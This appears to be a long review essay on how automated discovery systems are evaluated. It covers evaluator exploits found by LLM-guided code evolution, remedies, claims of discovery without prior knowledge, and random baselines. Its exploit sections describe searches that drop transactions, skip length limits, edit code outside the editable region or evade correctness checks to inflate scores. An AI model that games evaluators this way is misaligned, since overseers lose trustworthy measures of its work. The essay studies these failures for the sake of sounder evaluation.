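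In fairness, GenProg's developers used the normal measure for the time. *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020) notes that until about then researchers seldom judged such systems by actual correctness and instead counted the patches that passed all the tests. The re-examination was possible only because the developers had published their patches, tests and tools. Qi and colleagues wanted to include another system, PAR, but could not obtain its patches despite repeated requests. Westley Weimer, one of GenProg's developers, also co-wrote the collection that includes the stories of the empty list and the deleted files.

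### A scheduler that left out 99 of 100 transactions

A recent case shows how little it takes to create a flaw. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, compared three code-evolution methods, called EvoX, OpenEvolve and AdaEvolve, mainly to find out how results depend on the budget. They launched each method 40 times on each task and let every run go on for 200 iterations. In one task, taken from an existing benchmark, the evolved program has to put database transactions in order. Transactions that need the same data get in each other's way, so a good order finishes the whole workload sooner. The time until everything is finished is called the makespan, and the score is

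$$\text{score} = \frac{10^6}{1 + \text{makespan}}.$$

The evaluator has three workloads of 100 transactions each. Before computing the score, it checks that the program's answer is a valid ordering of the transactions *in that answer*. This check rules out listing a transaction twice but not leaving one out, and a shorter list has a shorter makespan. The results for the best program from each method follow.

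| Method | Transactions scheduled | Makespan | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 300 of 300 | 227 | 4,386 |
| OpenEvolve | about 255 of 300 | about 200 | 4,973 |
| AdaEvolve | 3 of 300 | 46 | 21,277 |

AdaEvolve's program schedules one transaction per workload and leaves out the other 99. It scores about four times as high as any earlier result, so the problem is easy to notice. OpenEvolve's program schedules two of the workloads in full and drops about 45 transactions from the third, which puts its score 13 per cent above that of EvoX's valid program. This is more worrying, because a reader would expect a gain of that size from a better method. OpenEvolve's program could easily have passed for progress if Oved and colleagues had not looked further after finding the first one.

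Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs ended on the extreme exploit. At that rate, somebody who ran it once would have had a 5 per cent chance of seeing the exploit, rising to about 15 per cent with three runs. Oved and colleagues see this as a reason to do more runs, because a larger search also tests the benchmark. But it does so only if somebody reads the winning programs; otherwise, more runs just make the published record more likely to be an exploit.

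### Other recent cases

Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, searched for programs that reduce the memory language models use. While a model processes a prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token (a word or piece of a word), and for long prompts these can take up more memory than the model itself. The evolved program decides which tokens to keep. In the final test it had to discard 88 per cent of them, and the score measured how well the model still handled tasks with long inputs.

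Two of four runs produced programs that scored 95.6, almost matching the 95.7 that the model scored with its full memory. This made Poudel and colleagues suspicious, and they found that both programs kept every token. An edit had removed the few characters of code that cut the ranked list of tokens down to the allowed length, and the evaluator did not check the length. With those characters restored, the two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0. The best existing method in the comparison scored 70.6, so neither run had found anything useful.

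The same exploit reappeared in a longer run, this time in a part of the program that the search was not supposed to edit. Comments in the file marked the editable lines. The team had assumed that OpenEvolve enforced these marks, but it neither enforced them nor mentioned them to the language model in its standard prompt. At iteration 1,264, the exploit displaced a legitimate program from iteration 1,073 that had scored 90.7. Poudel and colleagues reported the earlier program as the result of the run and described the later one as a measurement error.

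In mathematics, a scoring flaw can arise when a condition must hold at infinitely many points but the evaluator checks only finitely many. Georgiev and colleagues mention such "leaky" verifiers among the loopholes that AlphaEvolve found, for instance when a function has to be positive everywhere and the evaluator tests it only at selected points. The function $\cos(20\pi x)$ equals 1 at $x = 0,\ 0.1,\ 0.2,\ \dots,\ 1$, so an evaluator that tests only those eleven points will accept it, although it falls to −1 halfway between each neighboring pair. A finer grid makes such functions harder to find but doesn't exclude them. Georgiev and colleagues also saw exploits where the score relied on answers from a cheap and unreliable language model.

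Sakana AI, the company behind ShinkaEvolve, had to correct a public claim for a similar reason. In February 2025 it announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that searches for faster versions of the small programs that run on graphics chips, and reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. People outside the company tested the programs and found that some gave wrong results. Sakana AI then acknowledged that the system had found a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which let a number of programs avoid the correctness check. It said it had strengthened the evaluation and would revise its paper. Outsiders could find the error quickly because the company had published the programs along with the claim.

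### The rule for counting exploits

A team that finds an exploit has to decide how to treat the resulting score. Oved and colleagues kept every program that the official evaluator accepted, to keep their numbers comparable with earlier work. They disclose that the score of 21,277 does not come from a better scheduler, and one of their charts leaves out each method's two highest runs on this task. But their main table still ranks AdaEvolve first.

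The choice matters even for a reader who ignores the record score and looks only at what a typical run achieves. The average score of a single run is 4,766 for AdaEvolve, 4,255 for EvoX and 4,229 for OpenEvolve, each taken over the 40 runs. If both of AdaEvolve's exploiting runs scored about 21,277, the other 38 averaged

$$\frac{40 \times 4766 - 2 \times 21277}{38} \approx 3897.$$

If the two runs stay in the average but count as failures with a score of zero, the result is about 3,702. AdaEvolve is therefore the best of the three methods when exploits count as successes, and the worst when the team either drops them or counts them as failures. (OpenEvolve's average contains at least one partial schedule too, but removing that run lowers it by only about 20 points.)

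None of these rules is obviously right. Counting exploits as successes measures how well a method raises the score, which interests someone studying searches but not someone who needs a scheduler. Dropping the runs makes a method that often produces exploits look better than it is, because its failures are left out of the average. Counting them as zero may be too harsh, since the same run may have found a decent legitimate program before the exploit replaced it. Using the best legitimate candidate from each run, as Poudel and colleagues did for their long run, is probably the fairest treatment, but it requires a log of every candidate and someone to check them. Anyone who reports only one figure should at least state which rule produced it.

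### What the remedies catch and miss

The most direct remedy is to have a person or a model read the winning candidates. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) automates this step with a second language-model agent, which inspects each candidate after scoring and removes it from the pool of parents if it appears to exploit the evaluator. It is worth checking candidates during the search as well as afterwards, because one with an inflated score will be chosen as a parent repeatedly, and its descendants will carry the exploit.

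Ishibashi and colleagues tested the system on packing 26 circles. When the stronger of two OpenAI models wrote the programs, the inspecting agent rejected 7.8 per cent of candidates in one configuration and 16.6 per cent in another. It rejected none when the weaker model wrote them. They conclude that more capable models produce more exploits, but the evidence is thin because it comes from two models, one task and two runs per configuration. The inspecting agent was also always the weaker model, so in half of the comparison it judged programs written by a copy of itself. The runs without inspection do lend the conclusion some support, since the stronger model's programs reached scores above ten billion while the weaker model's never exceeded the plausible range.

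To compare runs with and without inspection, they discarded every score above 3 from the runs without it. This simple filter is mathematically safe. The circles can't cover more than the whole square, so $\sum \pi r_i^2 \le 1$, and for a given total area the sum of the radii is largest when all 26 are equal. That gives

$$\sum r_i \ \le\ \sqrt{26/\pi} \ \approx\ 2.877,$$

and no valid packing can score 3. With the filter, the stronger model's best result without inspection was 2.63599 in both configurations. With inspection it was 2.63599 in one and 2.63110 in the other. The agent therefore did not lead to a better packing than one line of arithmetic did, though it might catch smaller exploits that the filter lets through, such as circles that overlap very slightly. Nobody can say how reliably, because Ishibashi and colleagues did not measure how many exploits the agent missed or how many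 honest programs it rejected.

A second remedy is to look for flaws before the search begins. The version of AlphaEvolve described in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* includes a critique agent that reads the planned setup and warns of patterns that have led to exploits before. The 11 mathematicians in that study, who created more than 2,300 experiments, found it useful, but exploits still commonly appeared once the search was running. One user described a program that defined its own type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. AlphaEvolve does not let the search edit the evaluation function, but this exploit worked without doing so because the evaluator relied on the list's own definition of length. Such a critique can only warn of exploits that somebody has already seen or imagined. It takes few resources compared with a search that runs for days, so it makes sense as a first step.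 The study did not measure the agent's effect by comparing experiments with and without it.

The third remedy is to keep part of the evaluation out of the search's reach. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this for a search that improves a harness, the software around a language model that manages its tools and repeated attempts. The search could score versions of the harness on 160 tasks. After the search finished, Huang and colleagues froze the harness and tested it on 448 other tasks. A harness that only contained tricks for the first 160 tasks would fail this test.

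But both sets of tasks use the same scoring procedures, and most of these rely on a language model as judge. A harness that produced answers the judge overrates would therefore do well on the hidden tasks too. The transaction scheduler is a real example of a flaw that survived a second evaluation. Its workloads are random, so Oved and colleagues scored each run's best program again to reduce the effect of chance. The program that scheduled one transaction per workload kept its high score because the second evaluation had the same gap. Testing on new data can show that a candidate fits the old data too closely, but detecting a flaw in the evaluator requires a different evaluator.

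Researchers in program repair have more experience with this problem than those in newer fields. According to *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (2018), they have, since GenProg, either judged patches by hand or tested them with a separate suite of automatically generated tests. Manual judgments may be biased, because the people making them often built one of the competing systems. A generated suite can have gaps of its own, although they are unlikely to be the same gaps the search exploited.

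In several of these cases, people noticed the exploit because the score reached or passed a known limit. The cache programs scored as well as a model with its full memory, and AlphaEvolve's result on triangles in graphs went below a proven minimum. Working out such a limit in advance is one of the easiest precautions. It doesn't help with exploits that stay within the limit, as OpenEvolve's partial schedule did, so the documented cases probably overrepresent crude exploits.

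### Recording the evaluator and its history

The evaluator's code, including the scripts that run the tests, belongs in the report. A description in words would not have revealed GenProg's problem, because everybody believed the scripts checked that the patched program passed all tests. If the evaluator calls a language model, the model's name, version and prompt also belong in the report.

Next to the code, authors should list the conditions a valid solution must meet and say how the evaluator checks each one. For the scheduling task, these conditions include that every transaction appears and that none appears twice, but the evaluator checks only for duplicates. Writing the list takes a few minutes, and doing so before the search might have prevented the exploit. If a check is approximate, the report should state the approximation, for example "positive at 1,000 evenly spaced points" or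 "overlaps of up to 0.00001 allowed".

Exploits found during the search are results too. A useful record includes what the exploit was, how many runs it appeared in, how somebody noticed it, and whether candidates that used it had already served as parents. It also identifies who or what inspected the final candidates, because a report of no exploits means little if nobody looked for them.

Most teams respond to an exploit by fixing the evaluator, and the report should then separate the results from before and after the fix and specify what the team repeated. Poudel and colleagues repaired the two cache programs and scored them again, which shows how well those programs perform. It doesn't show what the search would have found with a sound evaluator, since the search may have used hundreds of iterations to develop an exploit. Qi and colleagues corrected the tests and ran GenProg's search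 again. It found no patch, a result about the method that rescoring could not have given them. Rescoring the final candidate with a corrected evaluator is therefore enough to support a claim about the product, but a claim about the method needs a new search.

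## Programs said to have discovered something without being told

Researchers making the strongest claims about method also say that the designers never supplied what the program found. They have said this about work on prime numbers, the laws of mechanics, the game of Go and, in September 2026, an enzyme system in viruses.

1. The designers gave the program no knowledge of the answer.
2. The program produced the answer.
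3. Therefore the method discovered it.

Readers can usually check the second premise by looking at the output. The first premise is that something was absent, so a single unreported item can make it false, and readers can check it only against a complete list of what the designers supplied. Even when it is true, the conclusion may not follow, because designers can leave out the answer itself and still supply operations that reach it in a few steps, data with everything irrelevant removed, or a scoring rule that hardly anything else satisfies.

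### AM and the prime numbers

Douglas Lenat wrote AM for his doctorate at Stanford University. Lenat (1976) writes in *AM* that the program started with 115 simple concepts, such as sets, equality and substitution, and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. He states that AM "is not told anything about proof, single-valued functions, or numbers". It still arrived at the natural numbers, multiplication, factors and primes. It also conjectured that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, though it could not prove this or anything else.

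AM stored each concept as a record with about 25 slots, mostly empty at first, for properties such as its definition, examples, generalisations and worth. An agenda listed tasks, such as finding examples of a concept, and the reasons for doing them. AM repeatedly took the task with the best reasons and applied the relevant heuristics, which filled a slot, defined a new concept or added tasks to the agenda. AM used the same heuristics to rate how interesting each concept was. It therefore had no separate evaluator, and Lenat's sense of what makes mathematics interesting, built into the heuristics, guided the search throughout.

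The route to the primes shows how much the heuristics did.

1. AM looked for examples of equal sets and found very few.
2. One heuristic says that if ten times as many cases fail a test as pass it, a weaker test may be more interesting. AM weakened equality and obtained "has the same length as".
3. A starting concept called Canonize looks for a standard form, chosen so that two objects pass a test exactly when their standard forms are equal. For length, AM could replace every element by the same symbol. Any collection of three things then becomes T T T, which can serve as the number 3.
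4. After AM had reached multiplication, a heuristic that recommends the inverse of any interesting function led to the divisors of a number.
5. Another heuristic applies to functions whose results can be put in order, and recommends the inputs that give extreme results. Applied to divisors, it picks out the numbers with the fewest.

Lenat says these numbers are the primes. But taken literally, the last heuristic gives only the number 1, which has a single divisor, while a prime has two. The working program must have contained something this English summary leaves out.

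Lenat first explains the chain backwards, starting from the primes, finding a rule that reduces them to divisors, and continuing until he reaches notions as basic as equality. He then suggests that one could collect heuristics by analysing many discoveries this way and writing a new rule whenever the analysis needs one. Such a collection would contain information about known discoveries even if none of its rules mentioned numbers.

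Some evidence favours AM. It proposed another extreme from the fifth step as well, the numbers with the most divisors for their size. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had studied such numbers decades earlier, but Lenat, who devoted an appendix to the idea, had not known of it and so can't have built it in deliberately. He also added a couple of dozen concepts from plane geometry and found AM almost as productive there, which suggests that the heuristics were not tailored to arithmetic alone.

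### What the printed rules left out

Ritchie and Hanna complain in *AM: a case study in AI methodology* (1984) that AM's techniques remained obscure despite its impressive performance, which made it a poor basis for further research. The thesis printed the heuristics in English, so they had to guess how some of them worked in the program. They could not tell, for example, how the program stored and ran the rules that suggest new tasks. Some rules began with words like "After trying to", but it was unclear how a rule could detect what the program had already tried.

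Lenat answered in 1982, before the critique was in print. He admitted some sloppiness, confirmed these guesses, and argued that the thesis was not too sloppy if readers could guess correctly from it. AM kept the rules for suggesting tasks in one list and ran all of them whenever the priority of the best task fell below a slowly changing threshold. It also kept a detailed trace of its current task and went through the relevant rules twice, so a rule could react to the failure of the others.

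Lenat also corrected the number of rules. The appendix lists more than 240, but the code often combined three of them into one, so by that count AM had about 150 rules, some of them very big. He said the control structure was as he had reported it, but admitted that he had not described the rules in enough detail. He wished his critics had chosen someone else's program, but agreed with their general point about reporting standards.

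The most important gap concerned passages that Ritchie and Hanna had found obscure, about code that wrote and tested very small Lisp programs. Lenat now called this a fundamental source of AM's power. He had referred to some of it as "hacks", meaning knowledge about writing Lisp, and he insisted that none of it was specific to mathematics.

Lenat and John Seely Brown (1984) turned this into a general explanation in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work*. (EURISKO was AM's successor.) AM's concepts were short Lisp programs, and Lisp's basic operations are close to those of elementary mathematics, so a small change to one meaningful concept often produced another. Equality is a good example. In Lisp, one can define the equality of two lists by comparing their first items and then the rest:

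$$E(x, y) = E(\text{first } x,\ \text{first } y)\ \text{ and }\ E(\text{rest } x,\ \text{rest } y).$$

Two empty lists are equal, and an empty list is never equal to a non-empty one. Deleting the first condition leaves

$$E'(x, y) = E'(\text{rest } x,\ \text{rest } y).$$

This program removes one item from each list at a time and returns "true" only if both lists run out together, which means they have the same length. Deleting one condition has turned a test for equality into something close to counting. If equality were a single built-in instruction, there would be no condition to delete. Lenat and Brown added that the advantage faded as AM's concepts moved further from Lisp's basic operations, because the concepts' definitions grew longer and random changes to them were seldom meaningful.

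Lenat's sentence about numbers may still be true, since nobody found a definition of number among the starting concepts. But numbers were only a few steps away in the language AM used to write its candidates. The critique does not refute the claim that AM produced these concepts. The claim that a few hundred heuristics are enough to guide mathematical discovery is much weaker, because it left out the contribution of Lisp. According to *Learning from am* (Ritchie 1991), very little later work built on the apparent breakthrough, and AM's behaviour proved difficult to replicate or extend.

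### Laws of motion from measurements

In *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (*Science*, 2009), Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson used symbolic regression, an evolutionary search over formulas. They recorded the movements of oscillators and pendulums and searched for quantities that obey a law, such as the total energy, which stays constant while a frictionless pendulum swings. The results included Hamiltonians (in these systems, the total energy) and Lagrangians (kinetic energy minus potential energy). They claimed to have found these "without any prior knowledge about physics".

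Rewarding formulas for staying constant does not work, because the formula "7" is constant too, and so is $\sin^2 x + \cos^2 x$. Schmidt and Lipson therefore scored a formula $f$ by how well it predicts the way two measured variables, $x$ and $y$, change relative to each other. The data give the true ratio $dx/dy$ at each of $N$ moments, and the formula gives a predicted ratio $\delta x/\delta y$. If $e_k$ is the size of the gap between the two at moment $k$, a pair of variables earns

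$$s = -\,\frac{\log(1 + e_1) + \log(1 + e_2) + \dots + \log(1 + e_N)}{N},$$

and the formula's score is the lowest $s$ among the pairs.

The best possible score is zero, for a formula that predicts every ratio exactly. Everything depends on how the predicted ratio is calculated. Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"*, extract this definition from the paper and its supplement for systems with more than one coordinate:

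$$\frac{\delta x}{\delta y} = \frac{\dfrac{\partial f}{\partial y} + \dfrac{\partial f}{\partial x}\dfrac{dx}{dy}}{\dfrac{\partial f}{\partial x} + \dfrac{\partial f}{\partial y}\dfrac{dy}{dx}}.$$

Multiplying out shows that the numerator is $dx/dy$ times the denominator. Unless the denominator is zero, the "prediction" therefore equals the measured ratio whatever $f$ is, so every formula gets a perfect score and a search would have nothing to guide it. Schmidt and Lipson worked through the example of a double pendulum's energy and took the agreement between the two ratios as confirmation, but any other formula would have agreed just as well.

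Since their program did find laws, it presumably used a different score. Hillar and Sommer suggest that it rewarded formulas for which

$$\frac{\partial f/\partial y}{\partial f/\partial x} \pm \frac{dx/dt}{dy/dt}$$

is close to zero, with one choice of sign. They tried this on data that Schmidt and Lipson had published for a simple oscillator. The published score was flat, while the altered one peaked at $\tfrac12\dot{x}^2 + 3x^2$, where a dot means the rate of change over time. A score based directly on Hamilton's equations, the textbook equations that connect energy with motion, peaked at the same formula. This makes the suggestion plausible but can't establish what the original program did.

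Hillar and Sommer then argue that the altered score already contains physics, so the claim about prior knowledge "appears to be false". How convincing this is depends on the sign. Let $y$ be the velocity $\dot{x}$. With the plus sign, the condition becomes

$$\dot{x}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x} + \dot{y}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial y} = 0.$$

They derive it from Hamilton's equations, but for a system with one coordinate it also follows from applying the chain rule to $df/dt = 0$. It means that $f$ stays constant, which would make sense for any moving system, physical or not. Here the designers contributed the decision to look for a constant quantity. With several coordinates, the objection is stronger, because $f$ stays constant as long as the contributions of all the coordinates add up to zero, while a condition on a single coordinate and its velocity requires that coordinate's contribution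 to be zero by itself. In suitable variables, Hamilton's equations guarantee this for the energy, but it doesn't follow merely from a quantity being constant.

With the minus sign, the condition is $\dot{y}\,\partial f/\partial y = \dot{x}\,\partial f/\partial x$. If $f$ is the Lagrangian $\tfrac12 m y^2 - V(x)$, this turns into

$$m\dot{y} = -\frac{dV}{dx},$$

which is Newton's second law for a force that comes from a potential. (Hillar and Sommer print it without the minus sign.) A Lagrangian generally changes during the motion, so somebody who was only looking for constant quantities would have no reason to reward it. Somebody who knew mechanics would. Hillar and Sommer also show that this version finds a Lagrangian only when the kinetic energy has a particularly simple form. That would explain why the program found the Hamiltonian of the double pendulum but not its Lagrangian, a failure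 one would expect if the score had the simple case built in.

In their defence, Schmidt and Lipson disclosed that their choices mattered. They explain in their supplement that they wanted to match the line through the data regardless of its direction, and that the sign can make the difference between Lagrangian and Hamiltonian equations. They also say in the main paper that the choice of measured variables steers the search. It tends towards energy laws when given velocities, and towards equations of motion when given accelerations as well. Their claim is defensible if it means that nobody gave the program a list of known laws, but not if it means that the setup was neutral about which laws it would find.

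Hillar and Sommer submitted their objection to *Science* as a technical comment. By their account, the journal eventually rejected it and they made it public themselves. The rejection is not evidence against the algebra, which readers can check in a few lines. It is harder to determine whether the score has physics built into it, because that depends on a formula that the published report apparently did not give correctly.

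### Selected data and supplied rules

The data can also contain much of the answer. BACON, a program that Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues developed from the late 1970s, rediscovered Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the sun, $D$, to the time it takes to orbit, $P$. If two quantities rise together, BACON tries their ratio, and if one rises while the other falls, it tries their product. Distance and period rise together, so BACON computes $D/P$. This ratio falls as $D$ rises, so BACON multiplies the two to get $D^2/P$. That rises as $D/P$ falls, so BACON multiplies those two and gets $D^3/P^2$, which is the same for every planet.

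David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter (1992) objected in *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy* that BACON received only the relevant data, already in a convenient form, while Kepler had needed years to work out which quantities mattered. Selecting the quantities in advance can greatly reduce the number of formulas to search. Suppose the law multiplies powers of the measured quantities, with whole exponents from −3 to 3. With two quantities, there are 49 combinations of exponents. Excluding the one in which both are zero, and counting each formula and its reciprocal as one, leaves 24 candidates, few enough for a program without any heuristics to try them all. With ten quantities, the same count gives 141,237,624.

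In 2017 DeepMind made a similar claim in the title of a paper, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Its program, AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing against itself, without data from human games. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Gary Marcus replied that people had supplied the rules of Go, a method for searching through possible moves, and a network architecture suited to patterns on a board. He took the program as evidence that good learning systems need built-in structure.

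He was right about the title, but DeepMind's paper, unlike the thesis on AM, has a section listing the domain knowledge the program used, including the rules, the scoring system and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board leaves the game unchanged. From this list, a reader can narrow the title's claim to "without human games or human advice about good moves", which is still a remarkable result. DeepMind then used one general method, AlphaZero, for chess, shogi and Go, and supplied the rules of each. Success in three games is evidence that the designers had not fitted the method to one of them, although all three are board games with complete information and exact rules.

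### The enzyme system of September 2026

Language models make the first premise harder to check, because nobody can read everything they learned from. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced a discovery in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system, recognisable by its repeated stretches of DNA, that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. The new system, ART, whose function is still unknown, combines a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA) with a long array of repeated DNA and a second gene.

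News reports often describe Anthropic as saying that Claude "helped discover" the system, as in The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. In its announcement, Anthropic makes the stronger claim that Claude "autonomously discovered" the system, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The preprint by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues makes this claim in its title, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*.

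The company described the search to several news outlets. Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that the scientists asked for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, and 950 agents (copies of the model that can plan and use tools) worked for 21 hours. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* adds that the agents processed about 210 million tokens. They found more than 200,000 genes for the enzyme and selected 20 for closer study, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. The company told reporters that people gave the initial instructions and did the laboratory work, while the agents decided which leads to follow.

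Part of the system was already known. Diario TI points to a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* that described such an enzyme, and a non-coding region beside it, in a virus called MarsHill. Anthropic acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, and claimed only that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and the extra gene as parts of a larger system. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, mentioned a comparable but distinct system described independently by a team at Stanford.

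A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently completed his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, wrote in an email quoted by Scripps News that his unpublished work described "essentially the same finding". He said he had used Claude extensively for that research.

Mestre's statement raises the questions of who found the system first and whether his findings reached the model that made the discovery. If his result is older than the agents' search, he found the system first, but the agents could still have found it independently. Lenat made this distinction for AM, whose concepts he called new to the program but not to mankind. For Mestre's findings to have influenced the search, he would have to have told Claude about them, the conversations would have to have entered the model's training data, and the model would have to have retained the findings and drawn on them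 during the search. So far he has said publicly only that he used Claude for the research, which could have been the first step.

Yoon and colleagues offer some evidence that Claude made the discovery independently. The session transcripts show Claude examining the DNA directly and noticing the unusual repeats, and the researchers trace this behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. A model that reacts to repeats in general would not need to remember this particular system to notice its repeats. But the transcripts record only what Claude did with the sequences, so they can't show whether something from training made one pattern seem more worth pursuing than another.

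Searching the training data for the Copenhagen findings would give more direct evidence, as would repeating the 21-hour search several times with a model trained without any of Mestre's conversations, to see how often ART reaches the final 20. Outsiders cannot do either. Anthropic should in any case describe the model's training in the report, since the company writes that a single team does everything from training Claude in biology to running the experiments. The prompt may have given "only high-level direction", but it was only a small part of what people supplied.

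### A version of the claim that readers can test

Taken literally, "without prior knowledge" is false for every successful search. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997) that any two searches that never try a candidate twice perform equally well when averaged over all possible ways of scoring a finite set of candidates. A search that reliably beats blind guessing on a real task therefore succeeds because something about it suits that task. If the phrase means only that nobody typed in the answer, it is usually true but uninformative, since it would also apply to BACON with its 24 candidates.

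The phrase "without being told" is informative when a paper names the knowledge withheld from the program and lists what was supplied instead. The table restates this section's claims in that form.

| System | Claim as made | A version readers could check |
|---|---|---|
| AM | It was told nothing about numbers | No starting concept defines numbers; the heuristics change short Lisp programs, and their code is attached |
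| Schmidt and Lipson's search | It had no prior knowledge about physics | It had no list of known laws; it used these variables, these building blocks and exactly this score |
| BACON | It rediscovered Kepler's third law from data | It found the exponents after people had chosen the two quantities |
| AlphaGo Zero | It mastered Go without human knowledge | It saw no human games; it had the rules, the scoring, the symmetries and a search method |
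| Claude and ART | It had only high-level direction | It had this prompt and these tools; a search of its training data for ART gave this result |

Such a list does not show how far the supplied knowledge was from the answer. One test is to give the same knowledge to a much cruder search. If that search also succeeds, the success is mostly due to the knowledge, as with the deletion-only program that matched GenProg. Another test is to keep the setup fixed and change the problem, as Lenat did with geometry and DeepMind with chess and shogi. This works best if the designers choose the new problem after finishing the setup, or let somebody else choose it, because otherwise they may have prepared for it without noticing.

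A list of everything supplied to a language model would have to include its training data, which is far too large to inspect item by item. A date can sometimes replace the list, as with the circle-packing record that appeared after the tested models' knowledge cutoff. Dates are less help with ART because the work in Copenhagen was unpublished, so no publication date marks when a model could first have learned of it.

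## How much the search space, the prompt and the starting point contribute

To find out which of the items the designers supplied mattered, researchers have to change one, keep the others fixed and run the search again, because a list of the items doesn't show this. They have done so for search spaces, prompts and starting programs, and in several cases the part people supplied made more difference than the search method.

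### What the no-free-lunch theorem says

Wolpert and Macready's theorem has the following exact form. Let $X$ be a finite set of candidates, $Y$ a finite set of possible scores, and $f$ an evaluator that gives each candidate in $X$ a score from $Y$. A search tries candidates one after another, never repeats one, and may base each choice on all the scores it has seen. Write $P(d \mid f, m, a)$ for the probability that search $a$ sees exactly the sequence of scores $d$ in its first $m$ tries. Then for any two searches $a$ and $b$, any $m$ and any $d$,

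$$\sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a) = \sum_f P(d \mid f, m, b),$$

where the sum covers every possible evaluator.

For example, if there are three candidates, A, B and C, and an evaluator gives each a score of 0 or 1, there are eight possible evaluators. One search tries A and then B. Another tries A, then C if A scored 1 or B if A scored 0. Each search gets the scores 00, 01, 10 and 11 on exactly two evaluators each, so each finds a 1 within two tries on six of the eight. Reacting to the first score doesn't help the second search, because an untried candidate scores 1 on exactly half of the evaluators consistent with that score.

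Under the theorem, all search methods perform equally well on average when every possible evaluator gets the same weight. Nearly all of those evaluators assign scores without any pattern, whereas real problems usually have one. In the circle packing, for example, making a circle slightly smaller lowers the sum only slightly. A search that relies on such regularities can beat blind guessing on every problem anyone cares about without contradicting the theorem.

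A report on a search that beats blind guessing should therefore explain why the method suits the problem. But the theorem applies to a fixed set $X$, and designers can also succeed by choosing an $X$ in which most candidates are good, so that blind guessing does well too. To tell these two kinds of success apart, a reader needs to know how blind guessing performs in the same search space.

### Random baselines in architecture search

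Neural architecture search looks for a good layout for a neural network, meaning the operations it uses and the connections between them. It normally scores a layout by training a network with that layout. Some early papers compared their methods with random search but allowed random search only a few evaluations.

In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) gave random search about as much computing as DARTS, a leading method, and stopped training weak candidates early. On a standard test of predicting words, random search reached a perplexity of 56.4, compared with a published 56.3 for ENAS, another leading method. Perplexity measures how uncertain a network is about the next word, so lower is better. On CIFAR-10, a test of classifying small photographs, random search had an error of 2.85 per cent, compared with a published 2.89 per cent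 for ENAS. DARTS did better than both on each test. But when Li and Talwalkar made all candidates share one set of weights, so that scoring them took much less computing, random search achieved a state-of-the-art result for architecture search on the word test and was comparable to DARTS on the photographs.

Random search still selects the best of many layouts. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, removed even that selection. For each of eight methods, they drew eight random layouts from the method's own search space, trained them in the method's own way, and compared their average accuracy, $Acc_r$, with the average for eight layouts that the method had found, $Acc_m$. The relative improvement is

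$$RI = 100 \times \frac{Acc_m - Acc_r}{Acc_r}.$$

This gave 40 comparisons across five image collections. In 13 of them, the method did worse than the average random layout, and it beat that average by more than 1 per cent in only seven. One method, PDARTS, beat the average on all five collections.

Yang and colleagues then trained 214 random layouts from the DARTS search space on CIFAR-10. The layouts' accuracy ranged from 96.18 to 97.56 per cent. Replacing the available operations with deliberately inefficient ones shifted accuracy by only 0.18 points, while changes to the training procedure shifted it by more than 3 points. Most of the accuracy therefore came from the overall structure and training procedure that people had designed.

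*Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) recommends reporting two baselines, a single random draw from the search space and random search. The single draw shows how good the search space and training are by themselves, and random search shows what simple selection adds.

Random layouts do not always come so close to searched ones. *NAS-FAS* (2020), a study of systems that detect fake faces, found that search beat random sampling in all four search spaces it tried, though the choice of space also mattered a lot. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) describes random search as often matching or surpassing more structured methods on a fixed budget. However, the reasons it gives mostly concern grid search, which works through a fixed list of settings. The safest conclusion is that a good score in a carefully designed space is weak evidence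 for a search method until somebody has tried random candidates there.

### Two simple baselines for code evolution

Gideoni and colleagues brought this kind of comparison to code evolution. Their circle-packing comparison was one of nine, all on problems from the first AlphaEvolve paper. The two baselines they ran against ShinkaEvolve do not favour high-scoring programs as parents:

- *Independent sampling* sends the language model the same prompt again and again, up to 2,000 times, and keeps the best program.
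- *Sequential sampling* asks for 20 programs, then for 20 more with three randomly chosen working programs from the previous batch in each prompt. After ten batches it starts again from nothing.

The table includes AlphaEvolve's published results for reference only, because its budget is unknown and probably much larger than the $20 per problem the others each had.

| Problem | Better if | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
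|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
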